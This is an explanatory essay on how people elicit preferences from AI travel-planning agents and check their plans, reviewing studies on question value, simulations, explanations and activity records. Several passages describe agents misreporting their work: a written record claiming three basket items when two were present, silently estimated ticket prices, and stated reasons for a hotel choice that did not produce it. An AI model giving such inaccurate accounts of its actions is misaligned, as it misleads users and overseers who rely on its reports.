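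People often discover what they want by reacting to something specific. One parent in the interviews was reading about child-friendly restaurants when she found a review calling one of them the noisiest the reviewer had ever visited. She had not listed noise as a requirement, but she rejected the restaurant at once because it would scare her child.

In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared asking users questions with showing them options. They adapted 88 trips from TravelPlanner and gave each a simulated user with hidden preferences. Every request left out a compromise that the user would have accepted. For example, a user might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but accept 3.3 if meals averaged under $30.

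An agent could get ten pieces of feedback, each of which was either an answer to a question or a verdict on a plan. It then revised the list of requirements, and a separate planner searched for a trip that met them. These were the results when Gemini 3.6 Flash did the revising:

| Requirements given to the planner | Acceptable plans they allowed | Allowed plans that were acceptable | Trips where the user accepted the final plan |
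|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12% |
| Revised after asking questions | 9.6% | 14.7% | 22% |
| Revised after showing plans that broke the request | 43.6% | 14.2% | 35% |
| Request with the missing compromise added | 53.8% | 26.5% | 55% |

The two middle columns give more weight to plans that the user strongly liked or disliked. On a 100-point score that combines those two measures, showing plans did better than asking by 9.7 points, and by 11.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the benefit came from the first few plans.

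The experiment somewhat favoured showing plans, because each trip contained a hidden compromise and people are bad at describing compromises in advance. Showing plans also led to many trips that the user would reject. When the same model was free to mix questions, plans and its own checks, users accepted between 31% and 36% of its final plans, so showing alone did no better by that measure. The users were simulated, but the majority choice of 20 real people matched the simulation in 11 of 12 scenarios, and their votes tied in the other.

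For the Lisbon group, asking is the better way to find out about the walking limit, since the traveller knows the answer and can give it in a sentence. An itinerary would reveal the problem only if someone noticed the 1.4 km walk. Showing plans is better for finding out whether the travellers would accept a smaller room to be nearer the centre, because they may not know until they see the room and the price.

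Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest showing the alternatives after the agent has finished its search, so that it doesn't have to interrupt the user. The aquarium agent could have returned separate prices for residents and non-residents. They consider this most useful when the stakes are high and the user's circumstances matter, and say it also works without a stored profile of the user. It is less useful when a mistake would do little harm or only one result is valid.

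### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about everything would be tiresome, so it needs a way to choose its questions. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the value of a question is how much its answer is expected to improve the decision.

Suppose an agent has two plans for Lisbon and thinks there is a 60% chance that the travellers like walking:

| | Likes walking (60%) | Does not (40%) | Average score |
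|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 80 | 20 | 56 |
| Plan Y | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Without asking, the agent should choose Y, which scores 60. If it asks, it can choose X for travellers who like walking and Y for the rest, so

expected score after asking = 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72

value of the question = 72 − 60 = 12.

The agent should ask if the time and annoyance of answering would amount to less than 12 points for the travellers, which is what asking is worth if they answer correctly. If one answer in five were wrong, asking would be worth 6.4 points.

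The question is useful only if the answer could change the plan. If a third plan scored 85 with both kinds of traveller, the question would be worth nothing, however unsure the agent was about the traveller's tastes, because the agent would choose that plan whatever the answer. With only X and Y, the question is worth most when the chance of liking walking is two-thirds, because the plans then have the same average score. At 90%, it is worth only 4 points.

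Asking about a need can be worthwhile even if few travellers have it. Suppose 5% of groups include someone who can't manage the walks in a plan. The plan scores 80 for other groups and 0 for these, while a plan with short walks scores 70 for everyone. Without asking, the agent should choose the first plan, which averages 76. Asking whether anyone would be unable to manage the walks raises the average by 3.5 points to 79.5, even though 95% of groups will answer "no". An agent that asked only when it was less than 90% sure would skip this question, because it would already be 95% sure of the answer.

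### Tests of the value-of-information method

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into an agent. It works as follows:

1. A language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, it estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the probabilities.
3. The agent calculates the value of each question and subtracts the cost of asking it.
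4. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks included guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness and shopping online from requests with missing details. In the flight task, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer.

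Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that asked no questions, asked a fixed number or stopped asking once they were confident enough. The method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the team had tuned the other agents to each task and its own method needed no tuning.

It did worse when questions were expensive. These are the net scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and diagnosis tasks combined:

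| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking a question was highest, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the method still asked questions. The researchers also chose the penalties themselves, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much a question annoys a traveller.

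The calculation depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are, and they were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for illnesses. If an agent put the chance of a walking difficulty at 0.1% instead of 5%, the question in the last example would be worth 0.07 points, and the agent would probably never ask it. The method was also limited to questions prepared in advance, so an agent using it could not ask about a need those questions didn't cover.

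### AlterAtlas

Huang, Du and Zhang (2026), in *AlterAtlas*, describe a tool that simulates how each traveller might experience a plan. It covers day trips on foot:

1. The user describes each traveller in ordinary language. A language model sorts the description into 12 categories, including pace, food and accessibility.
2. The model turns the description into variables that change during the day. Hunger, for example, might run from 0 to 100, rising with time spent travelling and falling after a meal. Fatigue and hunger are included by default, and the user can add others.
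3. The user marks places as "must go" or "want to go", and the tool drafts several routes.
4. The model takes each simulated traveller through each route. It uses reviews, photos and opening hours for the stops, and street images and elevation data for every 400 m between them. At each point it updates the variables and describes how the traveller feels.
5. The tool suggests changes, such as adding a rest. The user can accept them, edit the route or correct the description of the traveller, then run the simulation again.

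In Lisbon, the elevation data could show that an 800 m walk is a steep climb. If nobody entered a traveller's walking limit, the simulated traveller won't have one, but seeing its fatigue rise on a hill might remind somebody of the limit.

The same thing happened with other needs when 11 people tried the tool. One realised that a small restaurant might be unsafe for a friend with an allergy, and another ruled out a route that would have been too hard for an older father. The simulation's errors could also be useful, as when one participant saw that it had exaggerated her mother's back trouble and corrected the description.

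Huang and colleagues evaluated the tool in two studies. In the first, they created 51 imaginary travellers, drafted an itinerary for each and revised it by accepting every change the simulation suggested. Two people who knew the area rated both versions without knowing which was which. In the second, 11 participants planned one day with their usual tools and another with AlterAtlas, for at least two people or for one person in different circumstances.

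| Measure | Before revision, or with usual tools | After revision, or with AlterAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: fit with the traveller (1 to 10) | 7.78 | 8.28 |
| Experts: feasibility (1 to 10) | 8.10 | 8.24 |
| Users: confidence that the group would enjoy the plan (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 6.00 |
| Users: understanding of what to expect (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 6.73 |
| Users: help with identifying possible constraints (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 6.45 |

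The expert ratings are better evidence that the plans improved. Fit rose by half a point on average and improved in 31 of the 51 pairs, while feasibility barely changed. But the experts judged each plan against a written description of an imaginary traveller, so the ratings show that revision made plans match stated preferences more closely and don't measure fit with unstated ones. The study also didn't compare these revisions with ones made without a simulation, so simply asking for a better draft might have worked as well.

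The users' ratings rose much more, but they are harder to interpret because there was no fixed baseline. Seven participants used Gemini for the comparison and the other four used web search. Huang and colleagues reasonably wanted people to plan as they normally would, but this meant that AlterAtlas differed from each person's method in several ways at once. It had a 3D map and a structured process, and it required a description of every traveller. Writing that description might by itself have reminded participants of an allergy. The participants also used AlterAtlas second, after some practice at the same kind of task.

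Another weakness of the confidence rating is that the companions were not there, so both the participants and the program were guessing what those friends and relatives would enjoy. A convincing simulation could raise participants' confidence even if it was wrong. A language model produced the fatigue score of 72 using rules it had written itself, so the score is not a measurement, though it looks like one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that simulations may misrepresent a place or take a preference too literally, and one participant complained of the latter.

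Five months later, the researchers interviewed four participants who had since travelled using their AlterAtlas plan. All four said the simulations had been reasonably accurate about things like tiredness, and one had avoided a long, dull walk in the heat. They found the tool less useful for predicting specific experiences. The other seven had not travelled or had not followed the plan, so the interviews left out anyone who had rejected it. For now, simulations are best used to find questions to ask the real travellers.

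### Popular choices and individual taste

An agent that has little information about its users may recommend what most people choose. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* (2026) warns that language models could strengthen this tendency in travel, because the web text they are trained on contains so much about famous attractions.

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared people's own choices with those an agent made for them. In an online experiment, 348 people each picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. A generic agent then chose the same number of items with no information about the person, and a personalised agent did so using a 20-line summary of the person drawn from their ChatGPT history.

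The generic agent's choices were much more popular, and so less distinctive, than people's own, by 2.2 standard deviations. The personalised agent's choices were about 0.7 standard deviations more distinctive than people's own, but that doesn't mean they suited people better. Participants who made unusual choices themselves were generally no more likely to get unusual choices from an agent with this kind of summary. The personalised agent also chose a slightly narrower range of items on one of two measures of variety.

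An earlier study by the same team gave a less favourable result for personalisation. GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. Both the generic and the personalised agents favoured the more popular pages, though the effect was small and weaker for the personalised one. However, the personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more than the generic one did.

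None of these choices involved travel, and popularity isn't a fault in itself. A first-time visitor to Lisbon may well want to see its best-known sights. But if the agent would have given the same itinerary to anyone, its apparent quality isn't evidence that it suits these three people. If they always let an agent choose based on their past trips, they may also get the same kind of holiday every year.

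### Changing one assumption

Travellers can test how far a plan depends on them by changing one assumption and asking for it again:

1. Ask the agent to list what it assumed about the group, including how far everyone can walk, what they eat and how early they like to start.
2. Repeat the original request without any changes, to see how much the plan varies by chance.
3. Change one assumption, such as "one of us cannot walk more than 1 km", and keep everything else the same.
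4. Compare the part of the plan that the change should affect. Here, that is the longest walk.

If the original plan includes a 1.4 km walk and the new one stays under 1 km, the assumption affected the plan, and the travellers need to tell the agent which version is true. If the plan doesn't change, they should check the walks, because the original may already have suited someone with the limit, or the agent may have ignored the new information.

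The test also works with details that shouldn't matter. If the agent replaces the museums with shopping when only the travellers' nationality is changed, but keeps the museums when the original request is repeated, it is probably relying on a stereotype.

The agent's list may leave out a mistaken assumption, as the aquarium agent's might have left out its assumption about where the pupils lived. Each of the three Lisbon travellers should therefore read the plan separately and look for anything they couldn't or wouldn't do. The one who cannot walk far is most likely to notice the distance from the hotel to the metro.

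## Sources, reasons and activity records as aids to checking

Someone who reads the Lisbon plan closely may notice a long walk, but the itinerary alone doesn't show whether the museum opens at 10:00. Agents often also supply links to web pages, a sentence on why they chose a hotel or a record of the websites they visited. These additions can make a plan more convincing whether or not it is right. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted a chatbot's answers significantly more when they came with citations.

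### Why explanations rarely help

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a theory of when explanations are useful. It covers cases where an AI recommends something and a person makes the final decision. The argument runs as follows:

1. The aim is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone.
2. For that, the person has to accept the AI's right answers and catch its wrong ones.
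3. An explanation helps only so far as it lets the person verify the answer. A description of how the AI reached its answer is not enough, because an AI can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one.
4. Most decisions don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation contains.
5. Explanations therefore rarely improve decisions.

Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can let a reader confirm the answer without reading further, but this depends on the question. An AI that classes a film review as positive may highlight the enthusiastic sentences, but the reader would still have to read the rest to discover that the reviewer hated the film. If an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can stop there.

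The possible gain is easy to calculate. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, the person working alone is right with probability *h*, and the explanation always shows whether the AI is right. The person accepts the right answers and works out the rest, so

joint accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%. If the person can verify the AI's answers, the two together are right 82% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would reach 98%. Without verification, the person could do no better than follow that AI every time and reach 90%. The formula assumes that people do as well as usual on the cases the AI gets wrong. That may be too generous, since both could misread a museum's confusing website.

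Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the 24 cases where it didn't, they failed to do so in 21, and in the other three they also succeeded without the explanation. The two groups differ clearly, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. The test would have been stronger if independent judges who didn't know the results had decided this.

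### Three statements about Lisbon

A statement like "The museum opens at 10" is the easiest kind to verify, because a link to the museum's own opening hours can confirm it in under a minute, provided the page covers the date of the visit. Fok and Weld compare such cases to computing problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. They add that a check may be able to confirm a claim but not disprove it. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may still be another way out. Similarly, a broken link doesn't show that the stated opening time is wrong.

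A claim such as "This is the best hotel" is harder to check. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to say which exit is closest. They predict, but did not test, that users could check the answer if the AI drew the shortest path to every exit. Drawing only the path to the recommended exit would not help, they expect, because it doesn't show how far away the other two are.

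To check that the recommended Lisbon hotel is the cheapest, the travellers need prices for the other hotels as well as a page confirming that this one costs £800. Even then, they would have to trust that each price was the lowest available and that the agent hadn't left out a hotel.

No one can prove in advance that a traveller will enjoy an area. Psychologists who study group decisions distinguish problems that have a provable answer from matters of judgment, and this is a matter of judgment. An agent can still give relevant facts, such as that the bars below the hotel close at 2:00 and that the street to the metro is steep. The travellers can check both facts and decide for themselves whether they would like staying there.

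When people cannot verify a recommendation, they may go by who made it. In *crowdsourced recommendation vs. travel expert recommendation*, Park and Son (2025) ran two experiments with email advertisements for destinations. Overall, people responded more favourably to advertisements with a travel expert's recommendation than to those with one from an AI or a crowd of users, but they preferred the AI's recommendations for trips with a practical purpose. The experiments measured attitudes to advertisements, not the quality of the recommendations.

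### The maze experiments

The main experimental support for the theory comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected this was because reading the explanation had taken about as much effort as doing the task, so they varied the effort.

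In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the correct exit from mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually a path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

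| What varied | Participants | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | A drawn path reduced it in 50 × 50 mazes, but had no clear effect in smaller ones |
| Form of the explanation | 340 | Lower with a drawn path than with written directions such as "left, up, right" |
| Visibility of the mistake | 286 | Zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Payment for each correct answer | 114 | Lower at $0.50 than at $0.01 |

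The first three experiments shared some participants, and only 15 people saw the blue path. In the fifth experiment, 76 people placed more monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

The results fit the earlier calculation of when a check saves time. A drawn path saves people a lot of time in a large maze but little in a small one, where they can find the exit themselves. Written directions take so much effort to follow that people who had them accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation.

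A long paragraph explaining why the agent chose a hotel is similar to the written directions, because checking it might take as long as reading the reviews. A map with the walk to the metro drawn on it is closer to the path on the maze.

Designers can also force people to think, for instance by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. Making plans easier to check is more promising, since it doesn't give people a reason to reject a good one.

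The maze experiments gave explanations one advantage, because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. But if an AI travel agent cites a real page with last year's opening hours, the page may show no sign that they are out of date.

Skipping a check can also be reasonable. Fok and Weld object to judging people's reliance on an AI only by whether the AI turned out to be right. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, following the AI is sensible even when it fails. The same reasoning could excuse a traveller who didn't check the museum's hours, but it requires knowing how often the agent gets opening hours right, and few travellers know that.

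### What an agent can show

Different aids expose different errors, so a long list of links doesn't make up for a missing list of assumptions.

| Aid | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linked source with a date | A false or outdated fact, such as summer hours for a winter trip | A contradiction on a page the agent did not open |
| Live price page | A fare that has risen or sold out | A lower fare from another seller |
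| Screenshot | The wrong date or number of travellers | Anything outside the picture, or a later change |
| Stated assumptions | A wrong guess, such as "everyone can walk 2 km" | A guess the agent did not list |
| List of what it could not find | An estimate that looks like a fact | Information the agent never looked for |
| Summary with the full record beneath | A skipped step or an unofficial website | A mistake inside a step that looks sensible |

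A source such as a museum's web page needs two dates, the day the agent read it and the day the museum last updated it, because a page the agent read today may be out of date. For a group of three, a live price page should open with three passengers already selected, since a fare shown for one may not be available to all three.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without some of these aids. It reports three studies, separate from the data-analysis experiment described earlier, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a written record of each action, with summaries and screenshots.

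In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it did three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the results were wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

In the failed pizza order, the written record listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. A written record is the agent's own account of what it did, so a screenshot of the basket is better evidence.

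In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. A list of missing information would have shown all six the estimate. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The others could have learned of it from a list of assumptions.

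The full record contained much of this information, but participants found it repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Planning a trip is already demanding because information is scattered and choices depend on one another, according to *Generative AI as a Scaffold in Travel Decision-Making* (Kim, Tussyadiah and Kim, 2026). The paper proposes that AI can reduce the mental load by organising the information, but it offers a conceptual framework and does not test it. By the same reasoning, a short summary above the record could help, though it may leave out the step that went wrong.

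### Testing shorter records

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants had to decide whether finished answers were correct and could open the full record at any time.

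| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct verdict. The times include talking aloud, so they are probably longer than in normal use.

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable. This may explain why the flowchart did worst, since it can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the page. However, each kind of summary came with its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the errors in the specification tasks may have been easier to find.

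Participants' preferences also differed from their views on what worked. On average, they ranked the full record last of the four displays for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays as aids to checking put it first. A company that chose its display by popularity might drop the one that users thought best for finding errors.

The third study tested a redesign that combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent could not tell, or a red cross if the agent had found a contradiction. Selecting an item took the user to the relevant passage and screenshot. The 12 new participants each judged four answers with the original record and four with the redesign. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

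| Measure | Original record | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

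These counts follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with the original record as with the redesign. They gave two more correct verdicts with the redesign because they rejected right answers twice with the original record and never with the redesign.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original record, people who accepted an answer were more confident on average when it was right than when it was wrong, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the redesign, they were about equally confident either way.

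These figures are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. The standardised increase in confidence when people missed an error was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The intervals for overall accuracy and time taken to catch errors both include zero. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

The green ticks are one likely reason for the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met it. For the Lisbon plan, a tick beside "hotel available for all four nights" would be more reliable if it came from a separate program that had queried the hotel's booking system.

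Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. This limits what designers can conclude from the maze experiments. In the mazes, anyone who followed the path would reach the wall, so making the check easier exposed more errors. A travel agent can make a flight's price very easy to confirm, but the user may still miss that the flight leaves on the wrong day.

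### Sources that keep travellers on the agent's path

The links an agent chooses show where it looked, so a traveller who follows them may repeat its mistakes. A participant in the second study said of agents that provide citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through". In the third study, some participants wondered whether the agent had missed more reliable websites, and one said that it was possible to check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

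Several links may also repeat a single source. Suppose three websites each have a 5% chance of listing the wrong opening time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three copied the time from the same database, the chance is still one in 20. An agent that shows three matching links could make a claim look much more reliable than it is.

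The choice of sources may also reflect commercial interests. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* argues that travel recommenders must be transparent about how they balance the conflicting goals of travellers, suppliers, platform owners and local communities. An agent can provide a genuine link to one hotel's favourable reviews without ever having opened the page for another hotel that pays no commission.

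Travellers can do at least one search of their own, starting from their question rather than the agent's links. For example, they can find a museum's official website themselves, or check a hotel booking by searching the same dates on another site. It also helps to ask the agent which sites it tried but could not open, and why it did not choose a specific alternative.

Noticing a poor source helps only if the traveller acts on it. In the first study, one participant saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website and said that this defeated the purpose, but decided to trust the result anyway.

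### Reasons that did not produce the choice

An agent may explain that it chose a hotel "because it is quiet and close to the metro". A language model can write a sensible reason like this even if something else determined the choice. In the experiment with five invented hotels, models favoured the hotel at the top of the list but never gave that position as a reason.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether people can use an explanation to verify the AI's answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful (an accurate account of how the AI reached the answer). If a hotel is 300 m from the metro, that fact is useful to a traveller who cannot walk far, whatever led the agent to choose the hotel. A complete list of the numbers inside the model would be faithful but useless to the traveller.

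This is convincing for claims about feasibility, since a hotel either has a room or doesn't, but weaker for claims that a hotel is the best one. "Quiet and close to the metro" may be true of four hotels, and the agent may have picked the one that paid for promotion. The traveller could confirm every stated fact and still not know why the agent chose that hotel over the other three. Faithfulness also matters to people who use the same agent repeatedly, because they need to know what will influence its next choice.

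Asking the agent whether a sponsor influenced it only produces another explanation. Changing the input, for example by reversing the order of the hotels, gives better evidence because it tests what the agent does. An activity record can also help if the software around the model logs actions automatically and keeps them separate from the model's commentary. If the log shows that the agent sorted 60 hotels by "recommended" and opened only the first six, travellers know that it did not compare all 60, whatever reason it gives for its choice.

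## Whether checking makes confidence more accurate

A traveller should be less sure that an agent's choice is optimal if its log shows that it opened only six of 60 hotels, and surer if the log shows a thorough search. If the log reassures them whatever it shows, it raises their confidence without making it more accurate.

### Comparing right plans with wrong ones

To tell these effects apart, researchers have to show people some plans that are right and some that are wrong, with and without the aid, and record how often they accept each kind. Suppose they test two aids on 100 plans, of which 80 are right. These numbers are invented:

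| | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Good trips booked | Bad trips booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 70% | 60% | 56 | 12 |
| Aid A | 80% | 70% | 64 | 14 |
| Aid B | 80% | 40% | 64 | 8 |

Aid A only reassures people, like the attractive map in the first section, and about 18% of the trips they book are still bad. Aid B helps them tell right plans from wrong ones, and cuts the share of bad trips to 11%. A company that tested the aids only on right plans would think they were equally good.

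Reassurance can still be useful. Aid A adds eight good trips and two bad ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a bad trip is less than four times the benefit of a good one. It works because the agent is usually right and people were rejecting many of its good plans. They could get nearly the same result without an aid by accepting a random third of the plans they would otherwise have rejected, which would lead them to book 64 good trips and about 15 bad ones.

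The accuracy of people's confidence can be measured the same way, by subtracting their average confidence in wrong plans from their average confidence in right ones. Among the answers people accepted, this difference was smaller with the redesigned activity record that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested than with the original.

A traveller's confidence can be right on average without helping them tell good plans from bad ones. For example, someone who is 80% sure of every plan from an agent that is right 80% of the time still doesn't know which plans to reject.

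### Explanations for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made this comparison with real AI answers. They gave high school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. The AI's answer was right for four of the problems, and participants earned $0.25 for each correct verdict.

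One of the five groups of 25 saw only the model's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the reasoning text the model produced before answering, and a summary of that text.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
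| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. These results are more favorable than their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right ones by much more. Palod and colleagues also say that only the two-sided explanation improved people's verdicts on both right and wrong answers, but in their figures the summary also improved both, by a smaller amount.

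None of these differences is very reliable. Each percentage is based on about 100 verdicts, so the drop in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54% to 47%, is a difference of about seven verdicts and could be due to chance. The participants also could not look anything up, whereas a traveller can check the museum's website.

Still, asking an agent for reasons both for and against its choice takes little effort. An agent asked only to justify its choice of a Lisbon hotel would probably leave out the 1.4 km walk to the metro, which would matter to one of the three travellers. If it also had to argue against the hotel, it might mention the walk.

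### Taking part in the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge a plan better if they help to make it or watch the agent carry it out. The study gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking a morning flight from London to Amsterdam and an evening flight back, or planning a week in Japan that included a list of sights and hotels costing no more than 10,000 yen a night.

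The agent worked in two stages, and the experiment varied how far people took part in each:

1. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps. Half the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps, and the other half had to use the plan as it was.
2. The agent turned each step into an action, such as a search or a booking. Half the participants could approve each action, ask for another or specify one themselves. For the other half, the agent carried out every action automatically.

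The study had four groups of 60 to 64 people. Each person did all six tasks and said whether they trusted the plan, and later the result, to be correct.

For each task, He and colleagues measured calibrated trust as the share of people who either trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The table gives the range of this share across the four groups. The last two columns show how often the agent completed the task correctly in the two groups that could not edit the plan.

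| Task | Agent's original plan | Calibrated trust in the plan | Success, automatic | Success, actions supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 0.11 to 0.21 | 78% | 72% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 0.03 to 0.10 | 44% | 42% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 0.80 to 0.97 | 95% | 89% |
| Book flights | Correct | 0.82 to 0.90 | 98% | 91% |
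| Plan a week in Japan | Correct | 0.75 to 0.85 | 6% | 23% |

#### Trust in good and flawed plans

In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% of people trusted the correct plans and 87% trusted the flawed ones, so by this measure they could not tell the two apart. These rates can be calculated directly from the scores because everyone in these groups saw the same plans. People's high scores on correct plans and low scores on flawed ones are more simply explained by their trusting nearly everything.

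The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what each task required, which probably made them convincing. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

The 87% figures should be treated with caution. All the flawed plans involved money or repairs and both travel plans were correct, so nobody had to spot a flaw in one. Some of the flaws were also technical. For example, the currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step and so missed the second. The tutorial explained this rule, but a newcomer could easily forget it.

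A more serious problem is that the researchers graded the plans rather than the results. They counted the credit card plan as flawed, but the automatic agent still completed the task correctly 78% of the time. They counted the Japan plan as correct, but the agent nearly always went wrong carrying it out. Someone who trusted the first plan and distrusted the second would score zero on both, despite predicting the usual results. The measure shows that people didn't recognise the flaws in the plans, but it doesn't reliably show whether they could foresee a failure.

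#### What editing and supervision changed

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their changes slightly improved the currency plan, from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point quality scale, but made the three correct plans worse. The flight plan fell from 5.0 to 4.6 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the Japan plan to 4.7 and 4.6. Plans with full marks couldn't get better, but editing also lowered the quality of the TV repair plan, which started at 3.0 and had room to improve.

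Supervising the agent's actions helped most with the Japan trip. The agent was supposed to choose one of several suggested itineraries and often picked one that didn't match the request. People could notice and correct this by comparing the itinerary with the request. Success rose from 6% to 23%, although more than three-quarters of the supervised trips were still wrong.

Supervision did not help on every task. On the flight task, the success rate was 91% when people supervised and 98% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time when it worked alone and 56% when people took part in both stages.

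Taking part did not improve people's judgment of the results either. Calibrated trust in the result, meaning the share of people who trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one, was between 0.64 and 0.66 in all four groups. On the Japan trip it was only 0.37 when everything was automatic, so 63% of those participants misjudged the result. Only 6% had a correct result, so at least 57% must have trusted a wrong one.

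People who took part were less confident than those who left everything to the agent, and they found the work more demanding. So confidence can fall, as well as rise, without becoming more accurate. If a company made its agent ask for approval at every step, customers might become anxious and still accept the wrong trip.

Participants who reported more experience with automated assistants were slightly worse at judging the results (a correlation of −0.20), and so were those more inclined to trust technology in general (−0.17). Both correlations are weak, but they do not support the idea that regular users learn to spot errors.

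#### What still applies to newer agents

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared, and it ran in a simulation with a fixed list of actions. We can therefore infer very little about Muse or Dots from its success rates. A 2026 agent would be much less likely to choose an itinerary that ignored the request.

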